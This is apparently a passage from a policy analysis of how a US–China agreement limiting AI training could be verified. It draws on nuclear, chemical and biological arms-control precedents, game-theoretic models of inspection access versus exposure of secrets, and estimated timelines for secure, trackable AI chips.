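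At a factor of 300, a 20-kiloton explosion looks like one of about 67 tons. At a factor of ten it looks like one of 2,000 tons. A great deal therefore depended on the true figure, and for years there was no nuclear test to measure it:

| Year | Basis | Reduction in signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Latter's calculation | Up to 300 times |
| 1959 | Judgement of a US government panel | About 10 times |
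| 1963 | Romney's testimony to Congress | 200 times |
| 1966 | Measured: a 0.38-kiloton American test | About 72 times |
| 1976 | Measured: an 8- to 10-kiloton Soviet test | 12 to 15 times |

The Soviet test took place in a cavity 74 metres wide, which was too small to muffle the explosion fully, and stations as far away as Canada recorded it. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) estimates that even a 5-kiloton test would need a spherical cavity about 73 metres across and about 900 metres underground. Its seismology subcommittee judged that hidden tests of 1 to 10 kilotons were not credible for the countries that worried the United States, and that existing networks would probably detect them.

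The science mattered here. Latter's principle was correct, but measurements later ruled out the most alarming estimates for large explosions. In 1959, before those measurements, a cautious official could in good faith have feared that those estimates were right.

Even so, the evidence supports Gallagher's main point. The National Research Council notes with surprise that data on muffled nuclear explosions remain very sparse, although people had cited such explosions for 50 years as one of the main obstacles to a treaty. The US government seldom thought the question important enough to pay for experiments. Expense may be part of the reason, since one project in the 1960s spent more than $3.2 million without starting to dig its planned cavity. But officials who thought this uncertainty was the only obstacle to a treaty would have had a strong reason to find the money.

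Better data also did not end the argument over verification. The National Research Council corrected a claim that a 70-kiloton test could be disguised as a 1-kiloton test and escape detection. No country could fully muffle so large an explosion, and the treaty's network would detect a 1-kiloton signal anyway. In the Senate debate of 1999, opponents repeatedly said that the treaty was unverifiable. An article from the Federation of American Scientists argues that such concerns have long stood in for a larger disagreement about what keeps the country safe.

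Gallagher's argument has limits. A monitoring system that misses most large violations is inadequate by almost anyone's standard, so technology can be to blame for a failed treaty. Her argument applies best where monitoring is good but imperfect, as it was for underground nuclear tests from the late 1960s.

### When leaders decided to accept inspectors

Missile treaties show that a refusal to admit inspectors can end quickly. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors checked each side's declared stocks, watched the missiles being destroyed and could visit former bases at short notice. Much of this was counting and measuring, which officials could have done 20 years earlier.

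Gorbachev accepted visits that earlier Soviet leaders had called spying. The United States, which had demanded inspections almost anywhere, then scaled back its own proposal in 1987 after officials considered what Soviet inspectors might see at American intelligence sites and weapons factories. It had apparently been enthusiastic about inspections partly because it expected the Soviets to refuse.

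The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, covered long-range missiles and bombers and allowed 12 types of on-site inspection. Its successor, New START, signed in 2010, allowed two types and up to 18 visits a year. Smith (2020), in *Verification After the New START Treaty*, considers the later system far less effective. Defenders of New START could reply that there were fewer sites to visit and that each visit covered more. Either way, the instruments had not become worse since 1991, so the change reflects what the two governments wanted from the treaty. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

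Most of the world's chemical plants belong to private companies, whereas the missiles belonged to governments. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 still lets international inspectors into the plants. It relies on "managed access", under which the host can cover sensitive equipment, put away documents, log off computers and limit which samples inspectors analyse. If the host keeps something hidden, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance another way.

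The American chemical industry helped work out these rules, took part in trial inspections and supported the convention. It had commercial reasons to do so. Chemical companies did not want the public to associate them with poison gas. The convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay outside it, so American companies would have lost sales if the United States had not joined.

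The convention also allows any member to demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another country. The governing council can stop one only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues would let a single council member block such an inspection. But in the convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection.

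### When willingness was not enough

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. Chayes (2021), in *Arms Control and Verification*, explains that remote technology could not show whether a laboratory held biological or chemical weapons, and that the Cold War rivals could not agree on inspections that might have done so. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people. Outsiders could not establish that it came from a military laboratory until relations had improved.

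From 1995 negotiators tried to add a protocol with declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected their draft in July 2001. It said the measures would put American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk without giving enough confidence that states were complying. Daley adds that countries also quarrelled over export controls.

Both objections had some basis. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and a country can clean one out before inspectors arrive. A more thorough visit would be more likely to find evidence of a weapon, but it would also reveal more about legitimate products. Managed access worked better for chemical weapons partly because a militarily useful stockpile of poison gas weighs many tonnes, whereas a few vials are enough to start growing a biological weapon. The protocol would still have been weak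 if governments had been willing but detection had not improved, and better detectors alone would have left drug companies and biodefence laboratories with secrets to protect.

Verifying nuclear warheads is a more purely technical problem. Arms treaties have mostly limited missiles, bombers and launchers, which are large and easy to count. Under New START, inspectors could count the covered objects on the front of a missile, but they could not confirm that an object in storage was a real warhead or track it through dismantlement.

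The best evidence that an object is a warhead is the radiation it gives off, but a detailed measurement also reveals secrets of the warhead's design. Engineers have therefore built "information barriers", devices that take the measurement and show only a green or red light. The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that the host has not rigged it to show green.

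American officials tested inspections of warhead dismantlement as early as 1967. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on the problem together from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway ran joint exercises from 2007. No treaty yet uses any of the resulting methods. The work has been slow partly because no government has needed a finished system by a particular date. But countries willing to cooperate have studied the problem for decades without producing a device that rivals have agreed to trust, so part of the difficulty must be technical.

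### How AI compute compares

Large AI data centres are like missile silos in that they are big, fixed and visible from space. Small clusters are more like small underground nuclear tests, which are hard to distinguish from harmless events. But a training run in an ordinary-looking building is easier to hide from instruments abroad than an explosion, which sends a signal around the world that any country can record on its own soil.

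Private companies own most AI chips, as they do most chemical plants, so the Chemical Weapons Convention is probably the best precedent for bringing an industry into a treaty. Its managed access procedures would work less well at data centres. At a chemical plant, inspectors can often establish what they need from samples, quantities and the layout of the equipment without learning the company's formulas. At a data centre, the code and model weights are both the company's most valuable secrets and the best evidence of what the chips are doing. This is closer to the problem of inspecting warheads without revealing their design, and the sealed devices now proposed for AI chips resemble the information barriers developed for that purpose. They also raise the same questions about who builds the device and who can trust it.

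Chips, like fermenters, have many uses. The same cluster can run a chatbot, design drugs and do work for an intelligence agency. Daley places AI compute between missiles and biotechnology because a cluster is easier to see than a laboratory, but its purpose is harder to judge than a missile's. This mixture of uses is the starting point for Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's theory that transparency can also expose a state's weaknesses, and for Daley's argument that better monitoring can increase states' fear of this exposure.

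None of the older technologies changed as fast as AI. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty took 16 years to enter into force, but the delay did not make its limit obsolete, because 150 kilotons meant the same thing in 1990 as in 1974. If training efficiency triples every year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a compute threshold would have to fall to 1/81 of its original level after four years to have the same effect. Daley also points out that a model can gain new abilities without a new training run, by using more compute when it answers questions.

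Few companies make advanced chips, which gives AI verifiers one large advantage. Biological weapons inspectors have nothing comparable, because microbes reproduce and many firms sell fermenters. The AI verifiers' advantage would shrink if more countries learned to make advanced chips.

The Group of Scientific Experts may be the most useful precedent, since it shows that rivals can test verification methods together before they agree on what to limit. Daley recommends a similar effort for AI but warns that it could not take 20 years. Researchers from China and the West have begun to explore AI verification unofficially. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw on past cooperation between the two countries and discuss how they could develop verification methods that both would trust. They expect practical arrangements to require more research and testing.

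Researchers on AI verification would also need access to working data centres to test their methods, and the companies and governments that own those have to let them in. Seismologists, by contrast, had thousands of earthquakes a year to practise with, and any country could record them.

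## Would the United States and China accept verification, and would better technology change their answer?

Neither the United States nor China is publicly known to have offered to let the other check how it uses its AI chips. They have agreed to set up an AI dialogue and an alert channel, and in November 2026 their presidents met for the third time that year. It is hard to tell from their conduct so far whether they distrust the available verification methods or want no limits at all, because a government would behave in much the same way in either case.

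### The H20 dispute

China's clearest reaction to American chip tracking came in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia replied publicly that its chips do not and should not have backdoors or remote kill switches.

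Some in Washington argue for requiring tracking technology on the grounds that it is ready, but that claim gave Beijing a reason to suspect that Nvidia's chips already contained it. Nvidia could deny this but not disprove it, since nobody can yet show that an advanced chip is free of backdoors. A reliable way to inspect finished chips might therefore have calmed the political dispute.

The episode doesn't show that China would refuse mutual verification. Under the tracking that Congress had in mind, the United States would learn where chips in China are, and China would learn nothing in return. A government could object to that and still accept checks that apply equally to both sides. Representative Foster's plan to require a foreign licence for chips to run would give Chinese buyers a much better reason to complain than location reporting does, because it would give a foreign government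 control over the chips and not just information about them.

Washington has attached conditions to the chips it lets China buy. By May 2026, it had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, according to The Next Web. A laboratory headquartered in the United States must verify each shipment, buyers must certify that they will not use the chips for military purposes, and sales to China may not exceed half of Nvidia's American sales. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had placed few orders, which he attributed to its efforts to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The conditions may also have discouraged buyers.

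### Chips that American rules do not reach

Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that China is pursuing a "full-stack" approach to AI, which includes making its own chips. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in this. Even so, the Chip Security Act would apply only to American exports, so it would not cover any chip that a Chinese company designs and makes for Chinese customers.

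Such a chip breaks no American licence, so this is not a gap for export enforcement, but it is a serious one for an agreement. The United States would have to check Chinese chips, and China would have to check Nvidia's. The two governments could require similar security features in both, but each would then rely on signatures from keys that the other side's companies had installed. Network taps and power sensors are therefore more attractive, because they work with any make of chip, but installing them inside the data centre still requires the host's permission. Inspectors would also need access to Chinese chip factories to keep count of new production.

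A one-sided tracking mandate could make this harder by pushing Chinese customers towards domestic chips, so that American rules would cover a shrinking share of China's computing power. Nobody has measured how strong that effect would be, and Bessent's remarks suggest that China is moving towards its own chips anyway.

### Three summits in 2026

The two presidents met in Beijing in May. Officials told reporters that the governments were considering regular talks on AI risk, but The Next Web reported no schedule or signed text. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while the United States at first issued no matching statement. The paper warned that concerns over access, verification and relative advantage could easily disrupt such talks.

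The dialogue became official in September, after a three-day summit in Washington. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Both described the dialogue's purpose in almost the same words, as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue". The White House had said that both leaders agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

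On 10 November Bessent said that under the dialogue the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models and alert each other directly to serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Alerts are also voluntary, so a rival learns only what the other government chooses to report, and the alert gives it no way to check whether anything was left out.

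The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He first described the scope as "any military decisions" and then as "major military actions", which would cover far fewer cases. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), an account from China's state news agency Xinhua, mentions no such military agreement. It reports that President Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism.

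None of these accounts mentions verification. It may have come up in private. Officials who compare ways of testing models could also later move on to ways of checking each other's claims. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has recommended that the US government use the dialogue to prepare verification measures. The presidents' next chance to discuss verification is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

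In public, China sounds more interested in shared rules than the United States does. Xi called for common governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July. The next month a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing published an article titled *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026). Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). But China risks little by calling for rules that the United States is likely to reject. It is unclear from Xi's statements whether China would admit foreign inspectors to a data centre, and in 1998 China refused visits to most of its imported American computers.

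### Enough access to check, too much to accept

Two governments can both want an agreement and still find no way to check it that both can accept. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is so rare. As Daley summarises their theory, a state needs to see enough of its rival's activities to judge whether the rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. The problem is worst when states cannot see enough from outside and when permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building, as they would in many data centres.

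An example with invented numbers shows how a negotiation can fail this way. Suppose the two sides can set access anywhere from 0 (no inspection) to 100 (inspectors see everything). Full access gives the inspector an 80% chance of catching a large violation, but it exposes secrets the inspected state values at 60 points. Lower access reduces the chance of detection and the value of the exposed secrets in proportion. The inspected state values the agreement at 30 points, and the inspector will not sign for less than a 60% chance of catching a large violation.

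The inspector therefore needs access of at least 60/80, or 75 on the scale. The inspected state will allow at most 30/60, or 50. No level of access satisfies both, even though neither side plans to cheat. In general, a deal is possible only when

R/D ≤ V/E,

where R is the chance of detection that the inspector requires, D is the chance that full access provides, V is the value of the agreement to the inspected state and E is what full access would cost it in secrets. The left side is the smallest share of full access that the inspector will accept, and the right side is the largest share that the inspected state will allow. If R is larger than D, even full access is not enough, and no amount of goodwill can help until the methods improve.

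Several different changes could open some room for a deal:

| Change | Least access the inspector accepts | Most access the inspected state allows | Possible deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 50 | None |
| A sealed device halves the cost of full access, to 30 points | 75 | 100 | 75 to 100 |
| An AI accident raises the value of the agreement to 50 points | 75 | 83 | 75 to 83 |
| The inspector settles for a 40% chance of detection | 50 | 50 | Exactly 50 |

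Engineers could build the sealed device even if what the governments want doesn't change, and an accident could lead the governments to agree to a deal using existing inspection methods. A failed negotiation therefore doesn't by itself show whether technology or will was missing, because more of either might have led to a deal.

Real negotiations are harder than the example in at least one respect, because the United States and China would each inspect the other, so the condition has to hold in both directions. If one has more to hide or sets a higher standard of proof, it can block an agreement the other would sign.

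In practice, the amount revealed also rises unevenly from one level of access to the next. Counting chips exposes much less than reading code and may be enough to check some rules. Negotiators could make a deal easier to reach by choosing rules that they can check with the less revealing methods.

### Can research create political will?

*Verification for International AI Governance*, the 2025 report by Harack and colleagues, argues that better verification technology can change what the two countries are willing to accept. It compares their situation to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Each state would rather both hold back than both race, but the worst outcome for either is to hold back alone, so without verification both race. If each can see what the other is doing, it can hold back on the condition that the other does too. Both can then accept an agreement that was previously too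 risky, even though their goals have not changed.

Vice President JD Vance has given this view some support. When an interviewer asked whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks of AI became intolerable, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes the exchange to argue that a deal will work only if rivals can confirm each other's compliance. Better verification would at least partly address Vance's concern about China, though he did not promise to pause if China's compliance could be checked.

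Harack and colleagues try to avoid optimism by making four pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms will quickly increase what a given amount of compute can do. They also assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work. They still find that many agreements could be verifiable, though how soon depends heavily on the kind of agreement:

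| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | Verifiable after five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies on computers | No | Maybe |
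| Regulating what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Their finding that states could verify many AI agreements today is therefore less encouraging than it sounds. An agreement to limit training would come under the regulation of data centres, which they do not consider verifiable yet. Their plan for verifying such regulation needs special hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have checked and can use to analyse confidential data. They think this could work within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

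The table also helps to interpret the talks so far. The plan to share testing methods falls under sharing knowledge about AI risks, which needs little verification. The promise to keep humans involved in military decisions falls in the category that Harack and colleagues consider hardest to verify. The presidents apparently made that promise anyway, probably because it demands little of them and nobody expects to check it. They have not attempted an agreement to limit either side's computing, where a broken promise could do serious damage and the methods of checking are not ready. A lack of technology could explain this pattern, but so could both governments not wanting limits.

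The historical evidence for the argument is mixed. Harack and colleagues say that new ways of verifying missiles widened political options late in the Cold War and eventually made the INF Treaty possible. Yet Gorbachev's change of policy seems to have mattered more to that treaty than any new method, and good seismology did not lead to a complete ban on nuclear tests. Verification research is more likely to create political will when governments already want restraint and mainly fear that the other side will cheat.

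### Better monitoring can mean better spying

Daley argues that better technology could also have the opposite effect. His example is an agreement under which the United States and China must declare every training run above a compute threshold in advance and let the other side monitor it. The agreement would provide warning of large training runs without capping them, so both countries could keep developing AI. He calls it a weaker bargain than a cap but still useful, because it can make surprises less harmful.

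Even that modest agreement would reveal a lot. Someone monitoring chip inventories, network connections and workloads could learn how fast a country can bring computing power together and where its bottlenecks are. They might also find out which sites do national security work and how a leading AI company organises its research. A series of reports that look harmless individually could show how often a company starts a new experiment, and records of broken chips could show how reliable a country's computing base is.

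Better analysis of such data makes it easier to catch a forbidden training run, but also to infer secrets, especially if the analyst combines the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and purchase records. A government has to consider what its rival could learn from the data today and what future AI systems could learn from the stored data.

In the numerical example, suppose the sealed device is already in use, so the inspected state loses 30 points from full access. AI analysis then improves, raising the inspector's chance of catching a violation with full access from 80% to 90%. But the inspector can also infer more secrets, so the inspected state's loss from full access rises to 50. The inspector now needs access of only 67, but the inspected state allows no more than 60. Better analysis has therefore ruled out the deal that the device made possible, even though it has made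 monitoring better at catching violations.

Daley expects a spiral to follow. A government that fears spying provides less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying.

This is a good reason not to assume that every advance in monitoring helps, but it doesn't show that the harm will outweigh the benefit. In the example, a deal became impossible because exposure grew by two-thirds and detection by only an eighth. With the opposite proportions, better analysis would have made a deal easier. No one has measured either effect for AI data centres. The extra harm may also be smaller than it seems, because intelligence agencies already watch data centres, purchases and hiring, and will continue to with or without an agreement.

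Some of the exposure that Daley describes comes from the agreement's own rules. If a country must announce each large training run in advance, its rival learns the pace of its research, however secure the sensors are. An agreement could instead allow only approved programs at a site and have a device there report once a month whether anything else had run. The device would send 12 yes-or-no answers a year, which is far too little data to leak a model's weights. A late or missing answer might still draw attention to a secret project, but the rival would learn much less about ordinary research.

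### Letting the inspected side check the inspector

As a remedy, Daley proposes a requirement he calls "filterability". The system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, because an inspector's promise to ignore the rest is not enough. The inspected country should also be able to verify what the other side collected, kept and passed on.

Engineers can partly answer the question of what the other side collects. With Cankaya's network taps, for example, the operator could check for itself that only hashes leave the building.

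Once data reaches a rival government's computers, the inspected country cannot reliably confirm that every copy has been deleted. The safest approach is therefore to keep sensitive data in that country, or to let it leave only for a facility that both sides control.

Daley wants a technical body to test how much information each mechanism leaks, including when someone queries it many times or combines its reports with other data. Recent work has measured and reduced this leakage in six narrow verification tasks. He considers it only a conjecture that the same approach could limit what a state's intelligence services learn from a whole agreement, and he accepts that no safeguard can control what they learn from other sources.

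He also proposes organised tests of the doubts people raise about an agreement. The two sides would agree beforehand on what kind of cheating to simulate, disclose who pays for the tests and have independent teams repeat them. They would publish conclusions with uncertainty ranges, and a panel that both governments trust would handle the more sensitive work in secret.

If an opponent then claimed that some trick made the whole agreement unverifiable, there would be evidence about how well the trick works. The panel is the obvious weakness, because two governments that distrust each other's inspectors may also distrust each other's experts. Daley accepts that shared confidence is impossible without a panel both sides trust.

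### A joint paper by Chinese and Western scholars

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, twelve scholars from China, the United States and elsewhere published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. In it, Shih and colleagues examine how to turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims. "Develop AI safely" is too vague to verify, but someone could check a claim that a particular data centre ran only approved models last month.

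They then discuss three approaches they consider complementary: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by the names, oversight would include inspections and audits, proof would include cryptographic evidence about a computation, and infrastructure would include equipment such as network taps. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry.

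If that reading of the names is right, the methods that are most ready tend to reveal the most. Governments could send inspectors soon, but the inspectors would see a great deal. Zero-knowledge proofs would reveal almost nothing but are still far too slow for large models. Network taps are in between on both counts. The missing technology therefore matters politically too, because it would let a government prove its compliance without giving up its secrets.

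The paper shows that scholars from both countries can agree on how to describe the problem and on the need to develop methods that both sides trust. It commits neither government to anything, but unofficial work like this could be valuable later, as the seismologists' preparations were for the test ban.

### When a country expects to win

Verification solves a problem of trust between governments that would both prefer restraint, but it doesn't help if one would rather race. Daley points out that a large enough lead in AI might give a country a lasting and decisive advantage. The trailing country would probably welcome even a system of mutual warnings, but a leading country that believed this would have no reason to join one, because a warning would give its rival time to respond.

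Suppose winning the race is worth 100 points to a country, losing it is worth nothing, and an agreement is worth 40. The leading country, with an 80% chance of winning, expects 80 points from racing and refuses the agreement, while the trailing country, with a 20% chance, expects 20 and accepts. Perfect verification would guarantee that the agreement delivers its 40 points, but the leading country would still refuse because it expects more from racing.

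The leader's answer changes if it thinks racing is dangerous. If racing carries a 25% chance of a disaster in which the leader would lose 200 points, its expected gain falls from 80 to 80 − 0.25 × 200 = 30, and the agreement becomes the better choice. Doubts about the lead have a similar effect. If the leader had only a 35% chance of winning, it would expect 35 points from racing even without the risk of disaster. Daley therefore thinks mutual warnings are most plausible when neither side can be sure a temporary lead will last.

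Some American officials' remarks fit the reasoning of a confident leader. Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their technological lead. But neither said he expected a decisive victory, and a government afraid of falling behind might make the same remarks.

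China also has mixed incentives. Because it is behind, it would gain from slowing the leader down, which may be one reason it talks more about shared rules. But a cap on computing could keep it behind permanently. If its leaders expect Chinese chips to catch up, they may prefer to wait, or insist on limits that leave them room to grow.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a government refuses an agreement because it cannot verify compliance or because it expects to win, since a government that wants to race can always say that its rival would cheat. Its actions on verification are better evidence than its stated reasons. A government held back by a lack of trustworthy methods would have good reason to fund research, open some of its data centres for trials and put verification on the agenda. If it did none of these things for years, its complaint about cheating would start to look like an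 excuse.

A serious accident, or evidence about the AI systems themselves, might persuade a leader that the race is dangerous, but better monitoring cannot. Either could change a government's mind within weeks, much faster than engineers could finish the equipment needed to verify an agreement.

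## If governments agreed tomorrow, how long would verification take to work?

Suppose an AI system causes a disaster, and within weeks the United States and China agree to limit the training of advanced models. Political will would no longer be the obstacle, at least for a while. Inspectors could start almost immediately, but chips secure enough to replace most inspectors would take years to develop and spread. Published estimates for such chips range from two to twelve years.

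### What could start when

In the first weeks, governments could freeze the movement of chips, send inspectors to the largest data centres and switch off anything they cannot check. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, also propose putting American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies. Under their "whole-lab inspection", inspectors could read code, staff messages and logs of computing jobs. AI companies already keep most of these records, so opening them to inspectors could be quick.

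Whole-lab inspection could catch things that a sensor on a chip would miss, such as staff using AI systems to design better training methods. Choussat and Khoja conclude that a slowdown needs political will but no new technology. That seems right for known companies, but to find hidden projects they rely on sales records, satellite images and electricity data, which might leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They also play down the loss of trade secrets on the grounds that rival states can already steal most of them, which would not reassure a government that trusts its own security.

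Staffing would be a problem too. Putting ten inspectors at each of the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts would require hiring 3,350 to 13,250 people who understand AI software and are acceptable to both governments.

Within a year, location checks could reach many existing chips through firmware. Avellar classes ping-based checks as something that existing technology could support but that export enforcement does not yet use. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could learn to recognise approved jobs from their power readings in less than two years, although manufacturing enough monitoring equipment might take anywhere from months to years. Roughly, then, an agreement could build up its checks like this:

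| Time after agreement | What could run | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks | Inspectors and cameras at the largest sites; access to companies' logs; shutdown of chips nobody can check | Trained staff |
| Within a year | A register of declared chips; location checks through firmware; power meters and network taps at the first sites | Weak protection against a state that tampers with its own chips |
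| One to three years | Secure processors and tamper-proof enclosures added to existing servers | Unfinished designs, and the number of servers |
| After new chips spread | Metering and licences built into the chip | Chip design, manufacturing and replacement |

Some other projects would also take years. Scher and Thiergart allow at least two years to develop chips that can run models but not practically train them, and think such chips may be impossible to make. Protecting model weights from the most capable states could take many years. An agreement to control how people use existing models would need that protection, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model somewhere inspectors do not know about.

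### How long new chips would take

The most widely used estimate comes from CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers. They thought leading chip firms could make the necessary security features robust enough in 18 months to 4 years. Ansari adds four years for the chips to become widespread, a figure also attributed to Aarne and colleagues. The total is 5.5 to 8 years, which Ansari gives as "6 to 8+".

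A newer forecast from early 2026, *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, is less optimistic about chips that could withstand attack by a state. According to the forecast, CNAS gave a range of 4 to 8 years for fully tamper-proof designs, so the more familiar range may describe a lower level of protection. The forecast subtracts about a year for progress since 2024 and adds 3 to 5 years to replace the chips in major data centres.

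Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic. They allow 2 to 5 years for new chips, including the time for them to come into wide use, and 1 to 3 years to add a secure processor and enclosure to existing chips. They assume governments would make an emergency effort, which probably explains much of the difference.

| What would be ready | Development | Spread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure processors on existing servers, emergency effort | Not separated | Not separated | 1–3 years |
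| New chips, emergency effort | Not separated | Not separated | 2–5 years |
| New chips with strengthened security | 1.5–4 years | 4 years | 5.5–8 years |
| Fully tamper-proof chips | 3–7 years | 3–5 years | 6–12 years |

Harack and colleagues expect states could verify rules on data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort and used dedicated equipment instead of waiting for new AI chips. All these figures are expert judgements. No company has yet taken a chip of this kind from design to mass production, so the ranges may be too narrow.

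The estimates mostly assume ordinary engineering. The 2026 forecast states this and adds that advanced AI might speed up the work. IFP reports that Anthropic's models already significantly outperform people given the same time on a related task, making model training faster. But AI would help more with design and testing than with manufacturing and installation. If it halved the 18 months to four years of development and left the four years of deployment unchanged, the total would still be 4.75 to 6 years. Cheats could also use AI to look for flaws in the design.

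### Two starting dates for the research

Suppose the two governments sign an agreement at the end of 2028. In one case, serious research on secure chips begins at the end of 2026. In the other, it begins when they sign. With 18 months to 4 years for development and 4 years for deployment, the dates are:

| | Research begins at the end of 2026 | Research begins on signature |
|---|---|---|
| Development finished | Mid-2028 to end of 2030 | Mid-2030 to end of 2032 |
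| Chips widely deployed | Mid-2032 to end of 2034 | Mid-2034 to end of 2036 |
| Wait after signature | 3.5 to 6 years | 5.5 to 8 years |

Starting development early saves two years. The saving could be slightly smaller, because chipmakers might not put the features into their products until an agreement required them. If development finished in mid-2028 but production began only after the agreement was signed, the earliest date for wide deployment would move from mid-2032 to the end of 2032.

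Starting research early would help more with equipment added to existing servers. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this equipment would take 1 to 3 years to develop. With an early start, it would be ready between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029, so the agreement would depend on foreign inspectors alone for at most a year. If research began only when the agreement was signed, that period would last 1 to 3 years. Even a finished design would take time to install everywhere. The 2026 forecast cites an estimate that deploying add-on versions of FlexHEG's sealed processor would take 2 to 4 years if all went smoothly.

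An agreement could collapse before the equipment to verify it is ready. In Gan's illustrative example, cooperation lasts until month 18.9 of a pause, and the time a secret programme needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years. Cooperation would last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but neither country would have enough reason to start cooperating if it cost twice as much. Secure chips would arrive at least 42 months after signature, even with an early start. If the pause began on signature, the agreement would have to rely on expensive inspections until then, which is longer than cooperation lasts in the example.

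One way around this is to sign first and pause later. In Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree in 2029 but do not pause until 2035. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the plan allows one to two years to develop the verification technology and aims to track 98.5% of chips. If research on new chips began only in 2029, Ansari's total would put wide deployment between about 2034 and 2037, so the chips might not be ready for the 2035 pause. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that many of the systems Plan A depends on do not yet exist. He also doubts that monitoring can keep two governments committed as their relative power changes.

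### The chips already sold

Security features in new chips would not cover the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. How quickly secure chips would outnumber these depends on how fast the total grows. The table below assumes that every new chip is secure. In the first two cases, owners retire no old chips. In the third, they replace a fifth of their original chips each year and keep the total constant.

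| Years after secure chips go on sale | Computing power doubles every six months | Doubles every year | Stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% secure | 50% secure | 20% secure |
| 2 | 94% | 75% | 40% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 94% | 80% |

Gan's model assumes the fastest of these growth rates. Based on these figures, four years seems a reasonable allowance for wide deployment. But an agreement that caps the number of chips would slow the arrival of secure ones, unless governments pay owners to replace their old chips early.

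A small percentage can also represent a large number of chips. If total computing power doubled every year, today's 20.2 million chips would supply only 6% of it after four years, but they would all still exist. Plan A's target of tracking 98.5% of chips would leave out about 300,000 of those chips.

The longer chipmakers wait to add verification features, the more chips will lack them. If computing power doubles every year, three-quarters of what is running at the end of 2028 will have been sold after the end of 2026. Features added to chips now would cover most of the computing power in use under an agreement that began then. But Nvidia introduces a new architecture only every one to two years, so a feature that misses one design has to wait for the next.

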